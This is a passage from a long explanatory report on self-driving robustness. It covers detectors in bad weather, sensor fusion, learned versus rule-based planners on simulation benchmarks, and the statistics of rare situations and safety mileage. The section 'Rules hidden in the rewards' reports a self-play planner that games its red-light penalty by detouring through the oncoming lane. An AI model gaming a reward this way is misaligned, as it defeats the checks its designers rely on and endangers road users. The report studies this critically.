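All five detectors lost at least half their score at night. DETR's score fell the most, by 62.9 per cent, but it was already poor in daylight. The figures for individual classes vary greatly. YOLO11m's score for trucks fell by 91 per cent, but the night images contained only 22 trucks. The detectors' scores for people fell by 35 to 49 per cent, a more reliable result because the night images contained 829 people.

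The losses in fog were tiny on the ACDC images but large in Panwar and colleagues' simulation, most likely because the fog was different. Nobody measured the visibility in the ACDC images, and many of the labelled objects may have been close to the camera.

The two datasets differ in more than weather, since different teams collected them in different places with different cameras. Mahin and colleagues did not test the detectors on clear images from the ACDC locations, so some of the loss in rain, snow and darkness may be due to unfamiliar streets. They also did not retrain any detector on bad-weather images, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the loss came from detectors misreading the images and how much from information the images lacked.

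The study did not test a remedy, but the losses varied between detectors. Faster R-CNN kept 80 per cent of its daylight score on average, compared with 69 per cent for DETR. YOLO11m lost a larger share of its score at night than Faster R-CNN but still scored higher (0.32 against 0.28).

Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence matched how often they were right. For the three YOLO detectors, the average mismatch stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. The measure covers only objects that the detector reported. A pedestrian it misses completely has no confidence score, so a car that uses low confidence as a warning would get no such warning. At night, YOLO11m found 36 per cent of the labelled people, compared with 55 per cent in daylight.

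### Combining sensors

Developers who use several kinds of sensor can reply that these tests depend too much on cameras. Lidar works in the dark and radar works in fog, so a car that has both as well as cameras should lose less of its ability to perceive than a camera-only car, such as the Teslas whose crashes US regulators are investigating.

Experiments support this reply, with qualifications. In *RAF* (2026), adding lidar to one system that already had cameras and radar raised its average precision in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4 out of 100. But adding a camera to systems with lidar and radar sometimes improved their results in bad weather and sometimes worsened them, because obscured images acted as noise. The method proposed in *RAF* weights each sensor by its estimated reliability, which reduces the harm from bad images.

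Adding radar helped only slightly in Panwar and colleagues' simulation. With cameras and lidar, a detector scored 0.768 in light fog and 0.655 in dense fog. Radar raised the dense-fog score to 0.663, recovering about 7 per cent of the drop. The simulated radar faced forwards, covered only 43 per cent of the labelled vehicles and did not record how strongly each object reflected its signal. A better radar would probably help more.

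The way researchers usually test combined sensors also has a weakness. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that many evaluations use the same types of weather in training and testing. A good score then shows that a system can handle snow after training on it, but not that it could do so without that training.

To combine sensors well, software has to determine which ones are reliable. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on this with over 13,000 multiple-choice questions based on real camera, lidar and radar recordings, most of them from bad weather. Some questions asked whether an object was fully, partly or not at all observable by a given sensor, and others asked which action or path was safe. The models were poor at judging what each sensor could observe. They often chose a cautious action, but could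 not reliably locate the danger or pick the path that avoided it.

Yan and colleagues improved their own model by training it first in normal weather and then in bad weather. The test was hard for general-purpose models because it presented lidar and radar data as overhead pictures, which they rarely encounter. It also involved no driving. Still, a car that slows down without knowing where the danger is may stop in the wrong place.

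### Training on bad weather

Training on fog recovered most of the performance the camera had lost in Panwar and colleagues' experiment, but they trained and tested on the same kind of simulated fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) also tested whether training on simulated fog helps detect objects in real fog.

Researchers added simulated fog to 270,000 clear images published by Waymo. In 440 comparisons, people preferred these foggy images to ones made by an established method 93 per cent of the time. Detectors trained on a mixture of fog densities did about as well as those trained on a third more images with a single density.

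The benefit in real fog was much smaller. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on simulated fog, then on real foggy images, and compared them with detectors trained on the real images alone. With the usual training settings, the detectors did worse after training on simulated fog because they retained patterns learned from it. When the researchers let the detectors change ten times faster during the second stage, the simulated fog helped, but by no more than 0.0117 mAP. Simulated fog can therefore look convincing to people and still add little to what a detector learns from real fog. It may be more useful to a developer who has no real foggy images, but this comparison does not cover that case.

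### Adapting from a description or a few examples

Training on bad weather works only if somebody has collected or simulated the right kind. Some researchers therefore try to adapt software to new weather from a written description. PØDA, an early method from 2023, adapted a model that labels each part of a street image, using phrases such as "driving through fire". It used a second model, trained on pictures and captions, to estimate how the description would change the image features, then retrained the first model on the altered features. *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses an image generator to edit clear street scenes to match the description, trains on the edited images, and generally outperforms PØDA. Both methods still need somebody to name the new condition before the car meets it, and both concern labelling images, not driving.

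*Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (Khurram, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tests adaptation in closed-loop driving. Once a second, a language model received a description of the road, nearby vehicles and weather, and chose whether to speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on. The new method also gave the model its earlier decisions and the scores it had given them, so it could use this feedback to improve without retraining.

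In severe weather and three times the normal traffic, the safety score rose from 0.37 to a perfect 1.00 on one simulated map and from 0.80 to 0.86 on another. The score measures how much time the car leaves before a possible collision.

However, the scores fell because the language model had trouble deciding what to do in dense traffic, not because of bad weather. On the first map, with normal traffic and without the new method, the model scored 1.00 in clear weather and 0.98 in severe weather. With twice the traffic, it scored only 0.05 in clear weather and 0.54 in severe weather. The simulator also gave the model the position of every nearby vehicle as text, so fog could not hide them.

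## Learned planners and hand-written rules in unfamiliar situations

A simulator can give a learned planner and a hand-written one the same description of the street, including the exact position of every road user. This removes the effects of bad weather and poor sensors, so any difference in how the two drive comes from planning. Such comparisons, which researchers have run since 2023, are the most direct evidence on whether learned systems cope worse with change than fixed algorithms do. They cover only planning, because learned perception has no workable hand-written alternative.

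### How small errors grow when a planner imitates people

A planner that imitates human drivers learns from recordings of the situations those drivers got into. Suppose it steers slightly too far to the right and ends up close to the kerb, pointing towards it. Careful drivers are rarely in that position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. The planner is then more likely to make another error, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings. The planner's own errors have caused a distribution shift, even though the road hasn't changed.

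Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much damage this can do. Let *ε* be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice, measured in situations the expert gets into. Let *J* be the expected cost of a drive of *T* steps, where each step costs at most 1. Then

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *εT*².

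The square appears because one mistake can spoil every step that follows it. If *ε* = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the limit is 100 extra bad steps. About one drive in ten will contain a mistake, and if every step after it goes wrong, the mistake ruins half of that drive on average. Averaged over all drives, that is nearly 50 bad steps per drive, compared with 0.1 if errors did not build up.

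Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's examples and then drives by itself. The expert labels each situation it reached with the action he or she would have taken there, and the learner trains again on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the examples include the learner's own mistakes and how to recover from them. For a learner whose error rate is *ε* in the situations it reaches by itself, the limit becomes

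*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uεT*,

where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With *u* = 1 and the same *ε*, the extra cost is at most 0.1.

This improvement requires the learner to keep its error rate low in a wider range of situations, which is harder. The expert must also be able to recover quickly from a mistake. If the mistake is to pull out in front of a lorry, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. DAgger's full guarantee also requires enough rounds of training and adds a constant that does not grow with *T*. Both formulas give upper limits, so neither predicts how often a real car will go wrong.

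DAgger also gives a car no training in situations that never occur in its practice drives. It can teach the car to steer away from the kerb, but not to pass a crash scene if no practice drive includes one.

### How hand-written rules fail

A hand-written planner has no examples to drift away from. It fails when no rule fits the situation or when two rules conflict.

Suppose a lorry has broken down ahead of a self-driving car, blocking the only lane on their side of a solid centre line. One rule forbids the car to cross the line, and another requires it to keep moving towards its destination. If the first rule has priority, the car waits until somebody tows the lorry away. The programmer might therefore add an exception that lets the car cross when the vehicle ahead has been still for 30 seconds and the oncoming lane is clear.

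The programmer then has to define "clear". If the car has to travel 40 metres to pass the lorry at 5 metres a second, it needs eight seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in that time, so the lane has to be empty for about 150 metres. On a bend where the sensors reach only 100 metres, the car is stuck again. The exception could also let the car overtake a vehicle that has been still for 30 seconds at the back of a queue for a level crossing, which the programmer did not want.

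Programmers can give each violation a penalty instead of ranking the rules. If the penalty is 5 points for crossing the line and 0.1 for each second of waiting, the car will cross after 50 seconds. It will do this for both the lorry and the queue, unless there is another rule for distinguishing them.

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, ran into the same conflict when they designed a test of unusual situations. Their scoring system penalised driving in the wrong direction, but they had to switch that penalty off for accident sites and some parked vehicles, because a car could get past only by using the oncoming lane.

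### The tests of 2023 and 2024

The first large comparison used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes lasting 15 seconds each. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress, comfort and compliance with speed limits. A planner that causes a crash usually gets zero for that scene.

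The simplest hand-written entry was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), then more than twenty years old. It follows the middle of its lane and sets its acceleration by one formula:

*dv*/*dt* = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*s*₀/*s*)²].

*v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed it aims for, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*₀ the safety margin. On an open road, the car accelerates at up to *a* and accelerates less as it nears *v*₀, at a rate set by *δ*. When the gap shrinks to *s*₀, the last term reaches 1 and the car stops accelerating or brakes.

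This formula scored 77. The best learned planner, PlanCNN, scored 72, and the others scored between 50 and 55. The hand-written planner PDM-Closed, which uses IDM to generate its 15 candidate plans, scored 92. These scores fit Gigerenzer's argument for simple rules.

Dauner and colleagues also observed a learned planner drifting off course. Their own planner, PDM-Open, learned to forecast what the human driver would do next. It scored 86 at forecasting, against IDM's 38, but only 54 when it had to drive. In one scene it began to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road. Adding the car's recent movements to the inputs of a version without a map raised its forecasting score from 69 to 72 but lowered its driving score from 51 to 38.

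The test suited PDM-Closed in two ways. The planner's scoring of candidate plans closely resembled the benchmark's, and IDM, which PDM-Closed uses, also controlled the surrounding cars. The second advantage cannot explain the result, because PDM-Closed scored 93 and PlanCNN 73 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements.

A bigger weakness of Val14 was that most of its scenes were easy. Hallgarten and colleagues searched it for scenes where PDM-Closed scored below 60 and found 51. Twenty of those low scores came from faults in the simulation, and in eight more scenes the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. None of the 51 scenes was a lane change that required the car to interact with others.

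interPlan is a set of 80 scenes made by adding obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan recordings. The table gives the scores of two hand-written planners and two learned ones, GameFormer and DTPP, which were trained only on ordinary nuPlan scenes. GameFormer predicts how all the vehicles will respond to one another. DTPP generates plans with fixed rules and chooses among them using a learned score.

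| Scene | IDM (rules) | PDM-Closed (rules) | GameFormer (learned) | DTPP (learned scoring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road works | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Jaywalkers | 66 | 48 | 48 | 44 |
| Squeezing past a parked vehicle | 0 | 74 | 0 | 10 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane changes (average of three traffic densities) | 61 | 62 | 14 | 37 |
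| All 80 scenes | 31 | 42 | 11 | 25 |

Both kinds of planner did badly on interPlan, and the learned ones did worse. The hand-written planners kept 40 to 46 per cent of their Val14 scores. The learned planners kept between 8 and 46 per cent, and most kept either less than a fifth or about a third. Scores on the two tests are not strictly comparable, because interPlan also gives credit for completing lane changes and gives zero to a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle.

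The lane-change scores overstate how well the hand-written rules performed. IDM and PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so they never reached the target lane, but they still got more than 60 points for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one. The learned planners, GameFormer and DTPP, reached the target lane in about a third of the scenes and avoided collisions in 87 and 93 per cent. A third hand-written planner, which could change lanes, succeeded in 52 per cent of scenes and avoided collisions in only 80 per cent. IDM and PDM-Closed therefore owed their perfect safety record largely to not attempting the manoeuvre.

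Almost every planner failed at accident sites. Crashed cars rarely appear in recordings, so the learned planners had few examples to learn from, and PDM-Closed stopped behind the wreckage. A car that stops when its rules don't cover a situation is usually less dangerous than one that drifts out of its lane.

### Better rules and planners that practise

Hand-written planners improved first. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, 2025) extended PDM-Closed into SPDM, which can change lanes. PDM-Closed combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, and SPDM adds smooth paths into the other lanes along the route. Without any learning, SPDM scored 64 on interPlan with 60 candidate plans, more than 20 points above PDM-Closed, but with only 15 plans it scored 42, no better than PDM-Closed.

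The experiments also suggest that the learned planners did badly because they had no good response among their options, which made even a correct forecast of little use. Several of them drove no better when given perfect knowledge of what other road users would do. In one scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian when it had her true future path but missed her when it relied on its own inaccurate forecast. In another, which required several lane changes, none of the learned planners shown proposed even one.

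Other researchers skipped imitation and trained planners entirely in simulation with reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving. In self-play, the same network also controls the surrounding cars, so they improve as the planner does. A planner trained this way learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to, which removes the main cause of drift in planners trained by imitation.

The best-known example is Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), which trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in ten days and scored 93.8 on Val14, slightly more than PDM-Closed. *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.1 for a reinforcement-learning planner that used simple rewards and a thousandth as much training. By 2025, hand-written planners had lost their lead in ordinary scenes, though neither result is much evidence about unusual ones.

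*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, July 2026) reported the highest scores on both tests, 94.2 on Val14 and 70.9 on interPlan. The researchers are mainly at Applied Intuition, a vehicle-software company, and the scores are self-reported. Their planner uses no examples of human driving and has no hand-written planner to fall back on. They trained it in a simulator on real street maps filled with random traffic, road works, crashed cars and jaywalkers.

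The next table compares the main planners. Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive are recent imitation planners. "PPO", named after the standard algorithm used to train it, is a self-play planner from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*.

| Planner | Method | Ordinary scenes (Val14) | Unusual scenes (interPlan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 candidates | Hand-written | 92 | 42 |
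| SPDM, 60 candidates | Hand-written | 92 | 64 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 | 26 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85 | 37 |
| PPO | Self-play | 67 | 42 |
| TerraZero | Self-play | 94 | 71 |

The PPO planner and PDM-Closed got almost the same interPlan score, but they drove differently. PPO covered 70 per cent of the expected route, compared with 45 per cent for PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed scored higher for comfort (94 out of 100, compared with 11 for PPO) and for keeping to the correct direction of travel (100, compared with 61).

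On a larger set of 335 interPlan scenes, TerraZero's planner also scored higher for avoiding at-fault collisions (95.5) than for making progress (67.1). The collision score was below 100, so the planner still caused some crashes, even though all the positions were known exactly.

A teacher that learned by self-play can also make DAgger easier to use, because it can label far more situations than a person could. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the teacher received exact positions, while the learner had to drive from simulated camera images. The learner reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than one that practised directly from the images.

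### Rules hidden in the rewards

Reinforcement learning still needs hand-written rules, because somebody has to write the rewards. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained planners on a map of Tartu in Estonia. In their simulator, a red light was a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost points for crossing it. One planner learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go round the end of the line and enter the junction without a penalty.

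Engineers call this reward hacking, and it accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, the simulator used for the test, counted it as a violation if a car had crossed the line before the light changed, while the training rules did not. The Tartu planners had also received no reward for stopping at stop signs, and they generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming.

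On CARLA's standard test routes, the team's two planners scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They sometimes stopped partway through a tight turn although there was room to finish it, probably because the Tartu map contained few such turns. Gigaflow had trained on maps derived from CARLA, so the test routes were more like those it had trained on. Gigaflow was also about ten times larger and had trained far more. The gap is therefore weak evidence about self-play, but it shows how much a planner's results can depend on where it trained.

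Varying how the cars handled during training helped the planners. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car slightly different steering, acceleration and tyre grip, and did not include these values in the planner's input. Planners trained without the variations in steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond to the controls differently than in training. But the friction coefficient varied only from 0.7 to 1.3, so a wet road, at about 0.4, or an icy one, at about 0.2, would still be outside the range used in training.

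### How new the test situations were

In 2024, neither learned nor hand-written planners had been prepared for the interPlan scenes. The learned planners had trained on ordinary driving, and PDM-Closed's rules had been written a year earlier. Later planners of both kinds could be prepared. SPDM's designers knew the benchmark and wrote manoeuvres for rare situations. TerraZero's planner trained with traffic cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenes resemble its training scenes. It also trained alongside cars controlled by IDM, which controls the traffic in the test.

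They criticise SPDM because it needs different settings to do well on each benchmark. Their own planner is a single trained network, but they also adjusted its inputs for each benchmark, which changes its driving style without retraining it.

The latest interPlan scores therefore measure how well planners handle rare situations that somebody expected. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) offers 80 more scenes, but these combine ten starting points with eight templates, such as jaywalkers, accident sites and road works. A stricter test would remove one kind of scene from training. A planner that got past an accident site without ever having practised with crashed cars would have handled a situation that was new to it.

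Some tests have put planners in conditions that their training did not cover. One of TerraZero's planners trained only on American maps and then drove in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Its score for resembling real traffic was 0.747, against 0.748 for a planner whose training included Singapore. The map specifies the direction of every lane, so the planner had evidently learned to follow lanes instead of always keeping right. This is real generalisation, but it depends on an accurate map, one of the favourable conditions critics have in mind. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also relies on maps. It adapts a planner to a new city by self-play on that city's map, with no recordings of local drivers.

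A change in other drivers' behaviour caused more trouble. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes planners that trained against copies of themselves for 100 billion steps. They hardly ever caused a collision among these copies, but their collision rate was about ten times higher among cars controlled by IDM, and further training did not steadily reduce that rate. The planners had learned the habits of their training partners. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play planners may also behave unpredictably around people because they never learned how people drive.

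But a planner whose score falls further after a change can still drive better than one whose score falls less. In 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo recordings, the PPO planner outscored PDM-Closed in every kind of traffic tested, including IDM traffic (47 to 24). In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed scored higher in every kind. The busy scenes often required changing lanes or negotiating a gap, which PDM-Closed was never designed to do, so it lost points even in familiar traffic.

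Gigaflow and TerraZero vary the simulated drivers to try to prevent this over-fitting. Each car gets its own mix of rewards, so some are cautious and others pushy, and TerraZero adds cars that follow hand-written rules. This works for the driving habits that the designers vary.

Even an easier scene can cause problems if it is unfamiliar. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that learned driving models did worse when the surrounding vehicles were removed from scenes. The models apparently relied on other cars as cues, perhaps for where to go or how fast. IDM would not have this problem, because with no vehicle ahead its formula just brings the car up to its target speed.

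### Learned plans with rule checks

Many developers combine learned planners with hand-written rules. Waymo, for example, checks learned trajectories against fixed constraints. Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan competition with another hybrid, but its learned component adjusted only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never used. That component improved the forecasting score, but the rules alone determined how the car drove.

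Hallgarten and colleagues gave learning a larger role. Once a second, a language model read a description of the scene and chose a manoeuvre, such as merging left or overtaking an obstacle. PDM-Closed then worked out the path and speed ten times a second. The best version scored 53 on interPlan, 11 points more than PDM-Closed alone. But the language model often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting for oncoming traffic, and the car got stuck.

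A hybrid can also use rules to choose among a learned planner's plans. When FlowDrive's developers steered how it generated plans and used PDM's scoring rules to choose among them, its interPlan score rose from 37 to 44 and its Val14 score from 85 to 93.

The hybrid in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, until all 15 of its plans would cause a crash, leave the road or make no progress. The PPO planner then generates several actions, and the software simulates each for one second and picks the one with the best score. Against a mixture of aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, the hybrid scored 57 in the busy scenes, compared with 51 for PPO and 25 for PDM-Closed. In the random scenes it scored 68, compared with 60 for PPO and 61 for PDM-Closed. On interPlan it scored only a point or two higher than either planner alone, but its score for avoiding collisions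 was 97.5, compared with about 90 for each of them.

Rule checks have the same weaknesses as other hand-written rules. This hybrid's checks share PDM-Closed's constant-velocity assumption, so a plan can pass them and still be unsafe if a pedestrian starts to run. A check that forbids crossing a solid line would also reject the one plan that gets the car past the broken-down lorry. If the learned planner produces no good plan, the checks cannot supply one and can only make the car stop.

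Most imitation planners in 2023 and 2024 coped worse with change than hand-written planners did, but the best learned planner now leads the best hand-written one by about 7 points in interPlan's unusual scenes. The learned planner's developers had prepared it for those kinds of scene, as SPDM's programmers had prepared theirs, and this preparation seems to have mattered more than the choice between learning and rules. The tests don't show which would do better in a kind of scene that nobody has prepared for. A hybrid is the more cautious choice there, provided the car can stop safely.

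## Whether rare situations ever run out

Planning software best handles the unusual scenes it has been prepared for. Developers who expect the limits to recede assume that a growing fleet will eventually encounter nearly everything that matters. Gigerenzer's argument implies that it won't, because nobody can list in advance everything that may happen on a street. Which view is right depends more on how many kinds of unforeseen scene there are than on how often they occur.

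### Two worlds with equally many surprises

In two imaginary worlds, a robotaxi fleet meets one surprise, a situation that its software handles badly, every 10,000 miles. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, and the fleet meets each kind about once per million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each met about once per billion miles. At the start, a passenger could not tell the two worlds apart. In both, all surprises are equally dangerous, and engineers permanently fix each kind as soon as one car has met it.

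If surprises occur at random, the probability that the fleet has not yet met a kind with rate *p* after *n* miles is exp(−*pn*). The rate of surprises that remains is the sum over all kinds:

*R*(*n*) = Σ *p*ᵢ exp(−*p*ᵢ*n*).

| Miles driven | Risk left with 100 kinds | Risk left with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99% |
| 200 million | practically none | 82% |
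| 1 billion | practically none | 37% |
| 10 billion | practically none | 0.005% |

After 10 million miles, the fleet in the first world meets a surprise about once in 220 million miles, while the fleet in the second still meets one every 10,100 miles. Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles in 2026. Over that distance, a fleet in the first world would have met each kind of rare situation about 200 times, but a fleet in the second would have removed less than a fifth of its original risk.

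The comparison comes from *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop. Koopman made the surprises a hundred times rarer and the test a hundred times longer, at 1 billion miles. In his second world, the developer sees only 1 per cent of the kinds of surprise during the test, and fixing them raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

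Koopman argues that a developer who drives, waits for failures and fixes them will improve the vehicle quickly while the common kinds of failure last, and then hardly at all. He calls this limit a ceiling. His summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), warns that this process might never make a vehicle acceptably safe, so vehicles also need a way to detect when they face a surprise. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than a developer can afford.

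Koopman expects a long tail of rare situations, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways, and because every place has its own customs. His examples include students racing across a busy road from their bus just before classes start, and "parking chairs", which residents put out to reserve a space. He has not counted the kinds of surprise on real roads, and on a 2018 slide he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution".

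Real roads probably lie between the two worlds, with some common kinds of surprise and a great many rare ones. Zipf's law, a standard description of such a mixture, makes the probability of the *i*-th most common kind proportional to *i*^(−*β*), where a *β* closer to 1 means a heavier tail. If engineers fix each kind the first time it appears, the remaining risk eventually falls in proportion to *n*^(−(*β*−1)/*β*), where *n* is the number of miles driven. Halving the risk takes four times as many miles with *β* = 2, and 32 times as many with *β* = 1.25. The surprises never run out, but they keep getting rarer, and each halving of the risk takes more additional miles than the last.

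This assumes a fixed list of kinds of rare situation, which Gigerenzer would dispute. Suppose instead that new kinds replace old ones, and that each kind lasts on average for *L* miles of the fleet's driving. The share of the risk that comes from kinds the fleet has not met then settles at 1/(1 + *pL*). In the first world, that share is about 9 per cent for a fleet that drives 10 million miles during the average lifetime of a kind, and 0.1 per cent for one that drives a billion. So in a changing world some of this risk always remains, as Gigerenzer's argument suggests, but a bigger fleet has less of it.

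### Estimating how much is still unseen

An operator could find out which world it is in long before it had met every kind of surprise. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses only a log of past events. If the log contains *N* events, and *f*₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁/*N*.

In both worlds, a fleet records about 1,000 surprises in 10 million miles. In the first, it will have met nearly every kind several times, so *f*₁ and the estimate are both close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will each be the only one of its kind, which gives an estimate of 99 per cent. The estimates already differ after 1 million miles and 100 surprises, at about 37 per cent in the first world and nearly 100 per cent in the second.

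The Good-Turing estimate partly answers Gigerenzer's objection that nobody can divide up probability among possibilities missing from the list. It gives their combined probability without dividing it up or naming them. But it assumes that the next mile resembles the miles already logged.

To use the estimate, an operator would need to record every surprise, not only crashes, along with the miles driven and the conditions. It would have to keep counting each kind of surprise after engineers had fixed it, because otherwise no kind would appear twice and the estimate would always be 100 per cent. No robotaxi company seems to have published such a log, although much of the data should exist. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes on-board monitoring that saves a recording when an emergency system reacts, a driver unexpectedly takes over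 or the vehicle ends up in a minimal risk condition. These triggers miss any surprise that the car drove through without detecting it. The paper also quotes the safety standard ISO 21448, which requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a kind of situation. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes scenes by features that are present or absent, such as oncoming traffic or a pedestrian. Three independent features give 2³ = 8 classes, and twenty would give more than a million. An analyst can therefore turn a world where new kinds of situation run out into one where they keep appearing, just by describing the same roads in more detail.

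Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found this effect outside driving, in recordings from wearable motion sensors. Classifying the recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement gave 78, and a larger share of the probability fell in categories with few examples. With a still finer description, about 95 per cent of the probability fell in categories with fewer than five examples. They found nearly the same figure in records of 275 hospital admissions, but in so small a sample most diagnoses would have few examples anyway.

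Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, treat the question as a coupon collector's problem. They use a neural network to sort highway recordings into categories, then calculate how many recordings a dataset needs before it probably contains every category. To allow for categories missing from the data, they add a hypothetical one. The analyst has to choose how rare it is, and this choice can determine the answer. Collecting every kind would take about 5 million miles on average in the first invented world and 12 billion in the second.

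Engineers would do best to count two surprises as the same kind if one fix takes care of both. The number of kinds then depends on the software as well as the road. A system that needs separate training for a sofa, a mattress and a ladder in its lane faces three kinds, while one that avoids any solid object may face none. Better design can therefore shorten the tail of rare situations, a possibility missing from both Gigerenzer's principle and a simple count of miles.

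### How many miles show that a fleet is safe

Even if new situations never run out, a fleet could still be safe if it handled most of them well the first time. An operator can check this by measuring the total rate of harm, without knowing which kinds of surprise cause it. But serious harm is rare even with human drivers, which makes its rate hard to measure.

If deaths occur at a rate *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is exp(−*rn*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives

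*n* = ln 20/*r* ≈ 3/*r*,

which is the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher than *r*. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. They also calculated how far a fleet must drive if it does have crashes.

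| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

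The last row assumes that the fleet really is 20 per cent safer and allows a one-in-five chance that the test will miss it.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would have needed about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Waymo's cars have now driven 200 million miles, which is enough for every figure in the injury and crash columns, so researchers can use statistics from public roads to settle some questions they couldn't in 2016. For deaths, Waymo's total is near the smallest of the three distances and may have passed it.

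The largest distance, 11 billion miles, is still far away. If Waymo's 500,000 paid rides a week average five miles each, which is only a guess, they add 130 million miles a year. Reaching 11 billion would take more than 80 years at that rate, but less than seven if the annual distance doubled every year.

By then, however, the fleet would be running different software. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Strictly speaking, the count starts again with every major update and every move to snowier or faster roads. The human benchmark changes too. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and it covers motorcycles and rural highways as well as the city streets where robotaxis mostly work. A fairer benchmark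 for those streets could be lower, and the fleet would then need to drive further.

Testers can drive fewer test miles by concentrating on dangerous cases. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another, where sudden braking by the car in front causes a crash only at certain combinations of speed and distance. Random tests would mostly sample harmless combinations. Testers can choose the dangerous ones instead, usually in simulation, but to work out a crash rate they still have to know how often these occur on real roads.

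### Why rare cases are hard to learn

The same scarcity makes training harder, because the events that matter most for safety are so uncommon that most training examples contain no information about them. The transport researchers Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named this problem the "curse of rarity".

The common examples can even get in the way. At Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, work through a simplified case. Suppose that a rare scene makes up a share *p* of the examples and that a network trains on *T* examples, one at a time. The rare scene adjusts the network in the right direction about *pT* times. Common scenes adjust it too, and often inconsistently, because a driver may reasonably pass an obstacle on either side while each recording shows only one choice. These adjustments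 partly cancel out, but they leave random noise that grows as √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions in the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

*pT*/√(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*),

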